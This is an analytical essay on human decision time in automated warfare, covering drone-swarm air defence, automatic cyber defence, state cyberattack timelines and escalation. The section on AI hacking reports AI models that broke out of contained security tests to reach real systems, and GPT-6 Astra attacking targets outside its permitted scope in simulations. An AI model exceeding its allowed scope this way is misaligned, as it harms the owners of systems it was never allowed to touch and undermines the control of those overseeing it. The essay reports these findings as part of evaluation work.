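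Still, people had made most of the important decisions before the first launch. Iran had signalled that it would attack, the United States had moved most of its personnel off the base, and Qatar had closed its airspace. With civilian flights gone, a fast object coming from Iran was very likely to be a missile. The lieutenant could approve the whole salvo at once, or leave the system in automatic, with much less risk of hitting an airliner than the crew of the Vincennes had faced.

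## Defending against drone swarms and saturation attacks

Most long-range drones are slow enough for a person to decide whether to shoot one down. At 180 km/h, an attack drone takes 100 minutes to cover 300 km. But attackers rarely send one alone. In October 2025, Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukraine, nearly 24 for every missile, according to CSIS. (The Shahed is an Iranian design that Russia now builds as the Geran.) In a saturation attack, defenders can run out of people, guns or ammunition while each drone is still minutes away.

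Small drones near the front leave much less time. If a sensor first detects one at 600 m and it flies at 30 m/s, it arrives in 20 seconds. If a gun must stop it 100 m out and takes five seconds to turn and fire, the operator has about 12 seconds to decide. An operator who needs eight seconds to check each drone can check one but not two.

### How many drones people can check

If m operators each need s seconds to check a drone, then in T seconds they can check

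mT/s

drones. Three operators who take eight seconds each can check 3 × 120/8 = 45 drones in two minutes. If 60 drones are coming, 15 go unchecked. Eight seconds is already short, judging by the driving experiments. The formula also gives a best case, in which nobody pauses, no two operators check the same drone, and none of the drones arrives early.

The crew in this example is short of time mainly because it starts late. At 180 km/h, the drones cover the last 6 km of their flight in two minutes. If the operators start when the drones are 20 km away, they have 400 seconds, enough to check 150 drones or to spend 20 seconds on each of the 60. Over the full 100 minutes, one operator could in theory check 750. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a newsletter that compiles official daily figures, lists 707 drones in the largest Russian raid of November 2026.

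The limit on checking is the number of drones that reach one crew's sector at once, not the size of the raid, although no single operator could follow 707 drones across a country and radars lose track of low-flying ones. A crew facing small drones can't easily start checking earlier, because gaining another 40 seconds would mean detecting them at 1,800 m instead of 600 m.

### When there are too many to check

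A crew that can't start earlier can add operators, let software sort the drones, or approve firing on the whole raid at once. Each option changes the risk of hitting a friendly or civilian aircraft.

Suppose that one of the 60 objects on the screen is a friendly helicopter. An operator who looks at it for eight seconds recognizes it nine times in ten. Operators never mistake a drone for a helicopter, and they check objects in random order. Software that sorts the raid attacks the 40 clearest drones by itself and leaves 20 objects for three operators, who can then spend 18 seconds on each and recognize the helicopter 95% of the time. The software has a 2% chance of putting the helicopter among the 40. (All these error rates are invented.)

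| Method | Objects people check | Objects left alone for lack of time | Chance of firing at the helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three operators, who hold fire on anything unchecked | 45 | 15 | 7.5% |
| Three operators, with automatic fire at the rest | 45 | 0 | 32.5% |
| Four operators | 60 | 0 | 10% |
| Software attacks 40, three operators check 20 | 20 | 0 | 7% |
| One approval for everything in the sector | 0 | 0 | 100% |

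A fourth operator lets the crew deal with the whole raid, but slightly raises the danger to the helicopter. With three operators, there was a one-in-four chance that nobody would have time to deal with it. Sorting works well here because the operators can look longer at the doubtful cases, but it depends on the software. If the software had more than about a 5% chance of putting the helicopter in the wrong group, four operators would be safer.

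A single approval could be the safest method, although it does badly in the table because it covers everything in the sector. If commanders first order friendly aircraft out and this works 98 times in 100, the risk falls to 2% without anyone checking individual drones. Commanders could also limit the approval to objects within a certain range of speed, height and direction for the next ten minutes. The operators could then spend the two minutes looking for anything that doesn't belong to the raid.

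The Cipher Brief argues that when a reviewer can't keep up, a force should either narrow the task until the reviewer can properly assess it or admit that the decision is automatic and design its controls accordingly. By that standard, one careful decision to engage a whole incoming raid is better than 60 hurried approvals. A record of 60 approvals would suggest that the operator made 60 separate judgements, even if they made only one.

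### Mass raids and true swarms

The drones in a true swarm exchange information and adjust to one another. If defenders shoot down the drone meant to hit a radar, another takes over its target. People often call any large group of drones a swarm, including a mass raid, in which many drones fly at the same time but each follows its own route or its own operator.

The capacity calculation applies to both mass raids and swarms, but a swarm is harder to prioritize. A crew facing a mass raid can usually start with the drones that will arrive first or that are heading for the most important sites. Drones in a swarm can change their arrival order and targets while the operators are working through the list. This matters less when operators approve engaging the whole raid at once, because a drone that switches targets is still part of the same attack.

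Mass raids are routine in the Russia-Ukraine war. Russia sends decoys among the armed drones and varies their routes and altitudes. These tactics can defeat a poorly prepared defence even if the drones exchange no data. Drones that coordinate with each other have been used on a much smaller scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian troops had used software from the company Swarmer in more than a hundred attacks, typically with three drones. In February 2026 Kostiuk and colleagues found small teams of people and machines on the battlefield but no large autonomous swarms, which they thought less practical because communication and reliability are limited.

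Russia may have gone further. CSIS says that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, but that Russia has come closest with the V2U. CSIS later writes in the same analysis that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which seems to contradict the first statement. An autonomous drone is not necessarily part of a swarm, and there is no good public evidence that, by late 2026, either side had used a large swarm whose members coordinated their own attack.

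### Raid sizes and interception rates

Ukraine publishes how many drones Russia launches and how many Ukrainian defences shoot down or jam. In the table below, the December and March figures come from Kossov's *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026). The June figure comes from a speech by the defence minister, reported in Petrov's *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls* (2026). The September figure comes from Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026), and the October figures come from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). The November figures come from Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026) and a news summary, h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських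 БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026).

| Period | All drones stopped | Jet-powered drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80% | Not given |
| March 2026 | 90% | Not given |
| June 2026 | 91% | Not given |
| Late September 2026 | Not given | 55% |
| October 2026 | 75% | 66% |
| 22–28 November 2026 | 83% | 77% |

The October and November totals aren't fully comparable because October's covers only Shahed-type attack drones, while November's includes decoys. A single day's rate can also be misleading. On 30 September Ukraine reported stopping 84% of jet drones, including 146 in one daytime raid, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026), but the overall rate for October was much lower.

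Even so, it is fairly clear that interceptor drones helped Ukraine recover in the spring and that Russia then turned to jet engines. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) count about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July in *A war of drones*. The defence kept working against propeller drones and decoys, stopping 89% of conventional Shaheds in October and 91% of all non-jet drones in one week of late November. That week, 255 jet drones got through, compared with about 70 others.

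Russia's faster drones therefore seem to have lowered the interception rate more than larger raids did. Ukraine was reporting rates of around 90% at the time of the 11–17 May raids, when Russia launched 2,500 drones in a week, well above the 1,900 or so of late November. Raid size also explains little of the change from one night to the next. According to the news agency UNN, Ukraine stopped 126 of 141 drones on 18 November and recorded seven hits. On 27 November it stopped only 110 of 155, and drones hit 27 places, although jet-powered drones made up about half of each raid.

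*Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster drones can cut the reaction time of mobile fire groups, which are gun crews on trucks, from about a minute to as little as six seconds. The crew needs those seconds to aim and fire. An officer following the drone on radar can declare it hostile long before the crew sees it, since even a jet drone flying at an assumed 500 km/h takes 36 minutes to cover 300 km. The shorter reaction time therefore doesn't show that people have become too slow to approve each interception. Six seconds is also probably a worst case, because the extra speed alone would only cut a minute to about 22 seconds.

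The raids on Russia are larger, but the data are worse. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026), which relies on the Russian defence ministry, reports that the number of Ukrainian drones shot down rose from 118 a day early in the year to 537 a day in November. The record was 1,441 in the night of 16–17 November, or one every 30 seconds for 12 hours. Russia doesn't publish how many drones got through, so nobody can calculate an interception rate from these figures, and Owl Insight considers them heavily manipulated. (Its own missile figures need care too, since they show more missiles shot down over Ukraine in November than Russia launched.)

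### Interceptor drones and gun turrets

An interceptor drone is a small, fast drone that rams its target or explodes beside it. Radar or acoustic sensors find the target, and a pilot usually steers the interceptor by video, as with an attack drone. By May 2026 interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones, according to Harasym and colleagues.

The number of pilots limits the defence much more than the time an officer takes to approve attacks. Suppose a crew can reach drones within 15 km and needs eight minutes to launch, climb and catch one. A propeller drone flying straight over the crew at 180 km/h stays in reach for ten minutes, so the crew has time to attack only one drone from a group that arrives together. If 20 arrive together, the defence needs 20 crews, however quickly the officer approves the attacks. A jet drone at 500 km/h is in reach for only 3.6 minutes, so the crew has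 to launch before the drone comes into range.

Ukrainian developers are automating the pilot's work. Bohapov (2026), in *ШI-перехоплення* ("AI interception"), reports that a participant in Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, has built a system that automates 95% of an interception and has passed its first combat trials over the Kharkiv region. The percentage doesn't show whether the 5% left to the person includes the decision to attack.

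Automating the flight could help a great deal even if people still made that decision. If the 95% refers to time, a person would spend 24 seconds on an eight-minute interception. In ten minutes, one operator could then handle 25 propeller drones instead of one, provided there were enough interceptors and the tasks didn't all come at once. Automating those 24 seconds as well would help only if more than 25 drones came within reach at the same time, or if the radio link failed.

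Gun turrets automate the last line of defence. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel combines a heavy machine gun with cameras and software. According to Serowik (2026), in *Sky Sentinel*, it can detect, track and engage drones autonomously. It costs $150,000, has a short range and works less well in bad weather. In October 2026 UNITED24 (2026), the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, said that more than 12 turrets were protecting Kyiv and eight more would follow in the surrounding region. They have shot down jet drones, including the newer Geran-5.

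NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) cites an air force reserve officer who says the turrets attack a drone on its final approach by filling its path with fragments. At 500 km/h a drone covers 1.5 km in 11 seconds, so a machine has an obvious advantage in aiming. The drone's speed doesn't tell us whether crews let the turret fire without permission. CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (2026) describes the guns as AI-controlled, which could mean anything from steering the barrel to choosing the target. An officer could also authorize a turret to fire at a particular radar track a minute before the drone arrives, and the turret would then aim and fire at machine speed.

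A human gunner can still operate an uncrewed gun remotely. *Sea drone vs. air drone* (Vivdych, 2026) describes how, in October, a Ukrainian naval drone, the Sargan-3000, used a remote-controlled machine gun to shoot down a Shahed that a Russian operator was steering by radio. The gunner evidently had enough time to respond, at least against a single propeller drone.

### What a mistake costs at sea, at the front and over a city

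Whether a gun should fire at an object nobody has time to check depends on what else might be in the air. Let q be the chance that the object is friendly or civilian, D the harm expected from a drone that gets through, and F the harm from shooting down the wrong aircraft. Firing does less harm than holding fire if (1 − q)D > qF, which is the same as

q < D/(D + F)

The table applies this to four situations and measures harm in expected deaths. The numbers are invented. The small harm assigned to losing a friendly drone represents expected deaths among soldiers who then go without its help.

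| Situation | Harm if a drone gets through | Likely mistake | Harm from the mistake | Fire only if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 0.5 | One's own small drone | 0.1 | 83% |
| Ship at sea | 2 | The ship's own helicopter | 4 | 33% |
| City, civil flights stopped | 0.5 | An ambulance helicopter | 4 | 11% |
| City, airliners flying | 0.5 | An airliner with 150 people | 150 | 0.3% |

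At the front, mistakes may be common but usually do little harm, because most low-flying aircraft there are uncrewed drones. They are more dangerous when a helicopter is evacuating wounded soldiers or a gun has to fire low over friendly trenches.

A mistake at sea does more harm but should be rarer, since little besides an incoming weapon flies low and fast towards a warship. Bullets that miss also fall into the water. The main danger is to the fleet's own aircraft. In December 2024, after an attack by Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was protecting. Both crew members survived. A ship travelling alone with its helicopter on deck can therefore use automatic fire much more safely than one beside a busy carrier.

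Over a city with normal air traffic, mistakenly shooting down one airliner can kill more people than a whole raid. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A Revolutionary Guard commander said that the crew had mistaken it for a cruise missile, could not reach headquarters and had ten seconds to decide. Iran had had hours to decide whether to close its airspace, but had left it open.

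In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters while under attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to US Central Command. All six crew members survived. Accounts differ on whether a ground battery or a Kuwaiti fighter fired, so the case isn't evidence against automatic fire in particular. But it shows how easily defenders can hit friendly aircraft during a mixed attack, even those of an ally they are expecting.

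Ukraine has kept its airspace closed to civil flights since February 2022, so a turret in Kyiv can't hit an airliner. It can still endanger military aircraft, friendly interceptor drones and people under the falling bullets and wreckage. The same turret near a working airport would need a much stricter rule, such as firing only at objects below 300 m and outside the approach paths. Ukraine's experience is therefore a poor guide to how safe turrets would be in a country at peace.

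Automatic fire is easiest to justify when more drones are arriving than people can check, and when commanders have already cleared nearly everything else from that part of the sky. During a raid, a lone warship or a power station under closed airspace can meet both conditions. Neither condition lasts, so whoever switches on automatic fire also needs to decide when to switch it off. A helicopter that stayed on the ground during the raid may take off as soon as the raid is over, perhaps to collect the wounded, and could be shot down if automatic fire is still on.

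## Defending networks and preparing cyberattacks

"Cyber war at machine speed" covers two kinds of decision that allow very different amounts of time. Blocking traffic or cutting a computer off from its network may have to happen within seconds. An attack on another state's power grid or weapons programme has usually taken months or years to prepare. Network defence is easier to automate than gunfire, because a defender who cuts off the wrong computer can usually reconnect it.

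### How fast intruders move

An intruder who gets into one computer usually wants to reach others, such as the server that manages everyone's passwords. Security companies call the time between the first break-in and the first move to another machine the breakout time. This sets the defender's deadline, because one infected laptop is much easier to clean up than a whole network.

Governments publish little data on this interval. The nearest official figure comes from a warning about the Akira ransomware group that American and European agencies updated in November 2025. In some cases, the group had copied out a victim's data just over two hours after getting in. The security company CrowdStrike reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, down from 48 minutes the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells software for stopping intruders,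 and its average covers only intrusions that it detected.

Worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine without an operator, can be much faster. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of computers infected by Slammer at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. In 2017 the NotPetya worm brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds, according to *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018).

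Suppose an intruder takes the average 29 minutes. Software raises an alarm after 5 minutes, an analyst gets to it 10 minutes later, and isolating the computer takes 1 minute. That leaves the analyst 13 minutes to decide, enough time for a proper check of what the computer has been doing, and hiring more analysts would shorten the wait. No number of analysts would help against the 27-second intruder or a worm. Defenders often can't tell early on which kind of attack has begun, which is a good reason to isolate the computer first and investigate afterwards.

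AI is probably making the slower attacks faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses, so the usual defense of fixing them beforehand still works.

### What software can safely do by itself

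The NCSC advises defenders to judge an automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a similar list that adds time pressure and the chance that an enemy will manipulate the system. The table applies these criteria to some common responses.

| Response | Likely cost of a mistake | How to undo it | Who could decide |
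|---|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address | A customer or supplier can't connect | Delete the rule | Software |
| Isolate one employee's laptop | One person stops working | Reconnect it | Software |
| Isolate a server that many people use | A department stops working | Reconnect it, though lost orders may not come back | An analyst, or software if a worm is spreading |
| Install a patch on every machine | Some machines may not restart | Sometimes by hand, one at a time | A person, after a trial on a few machines |
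| Erase a computer | Data and evidence disappear | Restore from backups, if they exist | A person |
| Shut down industrial equipment | Production stops, perhaps dangerously | Restart, which may take days | An engineer who knows the plant |

The earlier test for striking first also works here, with less at stake. Isolating a computer before anyone has checked the alarm makes sense if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds C/(A + C), where C is the cost of isolating it by mistake and A is the extra damage an intruder would do while an analyst investigates. Suppose A is $20,000. If isolating a laptop by mistake costs $50, software should do it even when only one alarm in 400 is real. If isolating an ordering server costs $10,000, at least a third of the alarms should be real. (These amounts are invented, and an intruder on the server would probably do more damage than one on the laptop.)

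An enemy can use automatic responses against the defender. If a system locks any account after five wrong passwords, an attacker can lock out the whole staff by entering wrong passwords for every account. The defender could limit the damage by requiring a person's approval once the software has cut off a set number of accounts or machines in an hour, but this would also slow the response to a real worm.

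A shutdown can be easy to order but slow to reverse. In May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the American East Coast, found a ransom note on a company computer shortly before 5 a.m. Staff decided to shut down the whole pipeline to keep the intruders from reaching its controls, and had done so by about 6:10, a little over an hour later. They began restarting it five days after that. An automatic shutdown might have caused the same disruption in response to a false alarm.

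British officials disagree, at least in emphasis, about how much to automate. According to Computer Weekly, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has a plan for "machine-speed cyber defence" in which AI agents find and repair weaknesses without necessarily needing a person. But Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, wrote in September that nobody should rely on such agents yet (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

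Chismon argues that attackers can automate more freely because an attack clearly works or fails, and a failure does them little harm. A defender's software acts on systems that people are using, and it is often unclear whether its actions have succeeded. This is a strong argument against letting an agent rewrite a company's firewall rules, but a much weaker one against letting it isolate a laptop for 20 minutes.

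### When the fix causes the outage

In November 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost much of its classified internal network for three days. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems had not come back up after staff patched them. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the patches were for PHP, a common programming language. By the evening of the first day the agency had closed its headquarters to most employees, though sources said its intelligence work continued.

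There is no public evidence that the NSA hurried the patch or that software installed it without approval. ABC News' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026) reports that the agency called the work "routine maintenance". *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) adds that nobody outside knew whether AI had found the flaw. The case shows that even a well-equipped agency can disable its own network with a fix, which matters more as AI finds flaws faster. Ghanem reports that in a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and wrote acceptable patches for most of them. Even when a system writes a patch in minutes, finding out what else the patch breaks takes as long as before.

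Automatic speed can cause harm in network defense. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers' computers an update meant to help them recognize newly observed attack techniques. A mistake in the file crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't start up to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Sending the update to a few thousand machines first would have meant a short delay for everyone else, but it would probably have revealed the fault within minutes.

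### How long attacks on states have taken

The best-known cyberattacks on physical equipment began long before they did any damage. The times in the table start from the earliest preparation that investigators have found, so the real times may be longer.

| Attack | Earliest known preparation | Damage | Time between | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran | November 2005 | Late 2009 to early 2010 | About 4 years | Iran replaced roughly 1,000 centrifuges |
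| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | May 2014 or March 2015 | 23 December 2015 | 19 or 9 months | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
| Ukraine's power grid, 2016 | January or October 2016 | 17 December 2016 | 11 or 2 months | About a fifth of Kyiv lost power for just over an hour |

Stuxnet was a program that sabotaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never confirmed it. The security company Symantec traced its preparation to internet addresses registered in November 2005. An early version was in circulation by November 2007 and may have done some damage before 2009, so the time from preparation to first use could have been closer to two years than four.

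Stuxnet had to work without an operator because the Natanz plant was not connected to the internet. It changed the centrifuges' speed for less than an hour at a time, with about four weeks between changes, so that the failures would look like ordinary faults. Stuxnet was an extreme case of pre-authorization, because its designers chose the target and limits years in advance and had no reliable way to call the program back. It spread to about 100,000 computers despite the limits on its spread, which led to its discovery, but it sabotaged only equipment that matched the plant's.

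In Ukraine, hackers from Russian military intelligence got into three electricity distributors through emails with infected attachments. Investigators date this intrusion to around March 2015, but similar emails had gone to Ukrainian power companies since May 2014. The hackers spent months learning how each company ran its network. On 23 December, they remotely opened circuit breakers at all three companies within about half an hour, causing a blackout. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand.

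The 2016 attack on a substation near Kyiv was more automated. The attackers' software sent the commands itself, and it was also meant to disable protective equipment so that restoring power might cause lasting damage. The security company Dragos found that the attempt to disable the equipment failed because the attackers had written some network addresses incorrectly. The earliest firm evidence of the intruders in the relevant part of the network dates from October, two months before the attack. They had also learned a good deal from the previous year's attack, so two months is a poor estimate of how long a new team would have needed.

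### Maschmeyer's trade-off

In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer (2021) argues that such delays follow from how cyberattacks work. Attackers have to make someone else's system do something its owner never intended, without the owner noticing. This creates a trade-off between speed (how soon an operation produces its effect), intensity (how much harm it does) and control (whether the attackers can steer the effect and limit it to the target). Improving one usually worsens the other two.

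An attacker in a hurry has less time to learn how to cause serious damage to the target or what else might break. Causing more damage usually requires access to more machines, which takes time and gives the owner more chances to notice. Stuxnet was intense and fairly well controlled, but slow. The 2016 attack attempted more damage than the 2015 attack and lost control of the part that mattered most.

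NotPetya shows how much damage an attacker can do by giving up control over where malware spreads. Russian military intelligence released it through a Ukrainian accounting program's updates in June 2017, about ten weeks after first tampering with them. It spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and Russia's own state oil company, Rosneft. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

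Critics can object that speed shouldn't be measured from the first break-in, because states prepare before they need to. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. A government with access like that could cause damage within hours of deciding to. In June 2019 US Cyber Command disabled an Iranian database used to plan attacks on tankers, on the day President Trump called off air strikes. American officials said the operation had been prepared over weeks. Advance preparation doesn't refute the trade-off, but it can shorten the time between order and damage. It also gives governments plenty of time beforehand to decide under what conditions to use the access.

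Another objection is that a better team can make an attack faster, more destructive and more precise all at once. The group that attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 caused another outage in October 2022, after about four months in the victim's network. The security company Mandiant judged that the part of the attack that affected the power equipment may have taken as little as two months to develop. If skill and money can move the limits this much, the trade-off holds only for a given attacker with given tools. The theory is then harder to test, because its defenders can attribute any fast, destructive and precise attack to the attacker's greater resources.

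The evidence is also narrow. Maschmeyer's cases come from the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and operations that stayed secret would not appear in anyone's data. Other scholars, such as Harknett and Smeets in *Cyber Campaigns and Strategic Outcomes*, argue that many operations can add up to a strategic gain even if each does little. This is a fair point about the value of cyber operations, but it doesn't show that a large attack can be quick.

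### Whether AI has overturned it

The best evidence that AI has made break-ins much faster comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models each compromised a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

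| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the times and costs of the runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI built the network with professional advice and, unlike in its earlier tests, left no deliberate way in. According to AISI, the first model to complete an easier test did so in April, in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI thought that test would take a human 20 hours.

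The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the models' public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage on a live network. But AISI regards the results as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities, because a model that passes one test might also pass a harder one.

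AISI has published no time for human attackers on the same network, so the test can't show how many times faster the AI was. Some coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months AISI needed to build the network, but building a network is a different task from attacking it.

Attacking a power grid also differs from attacking a company's office network. To cause a blackout, an attacker has to learn which breakers matter, how operators will respond and how to keep the lights off. There is some evidence that AI can help with industrial systems too. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an Anthropic model completed AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in separate tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges but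 on none of the "Elite" ones.

How much a faster break-in shortens an operation depends on how long the other steps take. For example, a hypothetical attack on a power company takes nine months without AI.

| Stage | Without AI | AI speeds up the break-in | AI speeds up study and testing fivefold as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Learn how the plant works | 120 days | 120 days | 24 days |
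| Build and test the attack | 60 days | 60 days | 12 days |
| Wait for the right moment | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| **Total** | **270 days** | **211 days** | **67 days** |

Making the break-in 60 times faster cuts the total time by only 22%. If AI also speeds up the study and testing, the total falls by three-quarters, and nearly half of what remains is time a government chose to wait. The AISI result supports something like the middle column. The right-hand column is plausible given how quickly the models are improving, but no public test has measured it for a real plant.

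AI could ease Maschmeyer's trade-off as a larger and more skilled team would, by doing more reconnaissance and testing in the same time, but control may be difficult. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests that were meant to be contained. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its permitted scope more often than earlier OpenAI models did, though AISI ran those tests with OpenAI's filters off and with every action simulated. Even so, a commander who hands an operation to such a model may gain speed but lose some control over what it hits, as Maschmeyer's argument would predict.

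### Breaking in without causing damage

An intruder who has reached a power company's controls can spend years copying documents without ever operating a breaker. Breaking in and causing damage are therefore separate decisions, and AI has so far mostly sped up break-ins. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient, but not to change their goals much.

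Attackers usually face a deadline because they could lose their access to a network. The owner may replace a server or notice the intruder, wasting months of work. A commander who hears that the target will update its software on Friday may feel pressed to attack on Thursday, much as Trump's advisers felt pressed by the movements of Iran's leaders. Missing that chance doesn't leave the attacker's own country worse off, unless a war has already made it urgent to damage the target.

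Faster break-ins could reduce that pressure. A commander who could regain access in two days instead of nine months could let the Friday deadline pass, because losing access would no longer be a serious setback. But the pressure could increase if defenders use AI to find and close weaknesses just as quickly, because each opportunity would then be brief and harder to replace.

### Automatic counterattack

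Some defenders would like software to strike back at whoever is attacking them. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, told Wired that the agency was working on a program called MonsterMind that could do this without human involvement. The agency has never confirmed it. Snowden objected that attackers route their traffic through other people's computers, so the program might hit an innocent country.

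In February 1998, intruders broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators needed weeks to establish that the intruders were two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had been advising them. A program that retaliated within seconds against the apparent source could have attacked computers in the Emirates.

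Sophisticated attackers also plant false clues. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korea, but about two weeks later American officials blamed Russia. If a program identified the right attacker 95% of the time and struck back 40 times a year, it would hit the wrong target about twice a year. An enemy that understood the program could cause more of these errors by imitating a country it wanted the defender to attack.

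Even when the program finds the right computer, the computer's owner may be a victim. Chinese hackers have hidden their activity behind hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. With a court's permission, the US government removed the malware from those routers in an operation it disclosed in January 2024. A destructive counterattack on the same routers would have cut off internet access for the people the government was trying to protect. Hackers could use a hospital's server in the same way.

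The case for speed is strongest when a flood of traffic from thousands of hijacked machines is keeping an emergency service offline and disabling one control server would stop it. But defenders can usually filter the traffic first, and specialists can identify the control server and get permission to disable it before the next flood. When a program has already erased a company's files, retaliating won't restore them, so a government can take the days or weeks it needs to find out who was responsible.

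A counterattack can also start a larger conflict. The other side may have only been spying and now find its systems damaged, or it may have done nothing and mistake the counterattack for a first strike. If it has automated its own response, several exchanges could take place before anyone in either government knows about the first. The danger is greatest if the counterattack reaches a network that also serves nuclear forces, because the country that owns the network might fear that an armed attack is coming.

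### Who has to approve an attack

A 2012 US presidential directive, which Snowden leaked, required the president's approval for any cyber operation likely to have "significant consequences", including deaths, serious damage to property and retaliation against the United States. The directive let department heads act without that approval in some emergencies, subject to conditions.

A 2018 memorandum replaced it and let the president delegate defined powers to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. The text is classified, so outsiders don't know exactly what its limits are or how far down the chain of command the authority can go. A law Congress passed that year lets the president authorize Cyber Command to disrupt sustained cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The defense secretary must notify the armed services committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive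 operations. Private companies generally can't strike back, because American law forbids breaking into other people's computers even in response to an attack.

These rules make some fast operations possible by moving a human decision earlier, but they don't show whether the United States lets software choose a target and attack it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't settle that question, because the 2023 version explicitly excludes cyber capabilities. The directive can require a senior review before the military fields an autonomous drone, but it doesn't require one for an autonomous hacking program.

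## How speed at one stage puts pressure on the others

The main objection to judging each decision by its own deadline is that a decision that can take weeks today may have to be made faster once the forces around it speed up. A government can't spend three weeks deciding on war if its automatic weapons have already started one. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* doubts that any government will let machines launch nuclear weapons, but includes machine speed among the ways AI makes people more likely to choose war.

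### Automatic defences that set each other off

Suppose a warship's automatic defences shoot down a patrol drone that came too close, and the drone's escort has standing orders to fire at whatever attacked it. Both sides may consider their rules defensive. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) call escalation accidental when a state does something it never intended, such as through a malfunction, and inadvertent when it acts on purpose without knowing that it is crossing the other side's red line. They knew of no accidental war, but argued that the need to fight at machine speed could make unintended escalation more likely.

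Whether the first shot leads to a battle depends on how many more it provokes. If each shot provokes r others on average and r is below 1, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

If each shot provokes an average of r further shots, the expected total, including the first, is 1.25 shots at r = 0.2 and ten at r = 0.9. When r is above 1, the exchange tends to grow until someone stops it or runs out of ammunition. A system that only intercepts incoming missiles keeps r low because an interception kills nobody on the other side, while one that also fires at the launcher raises r.

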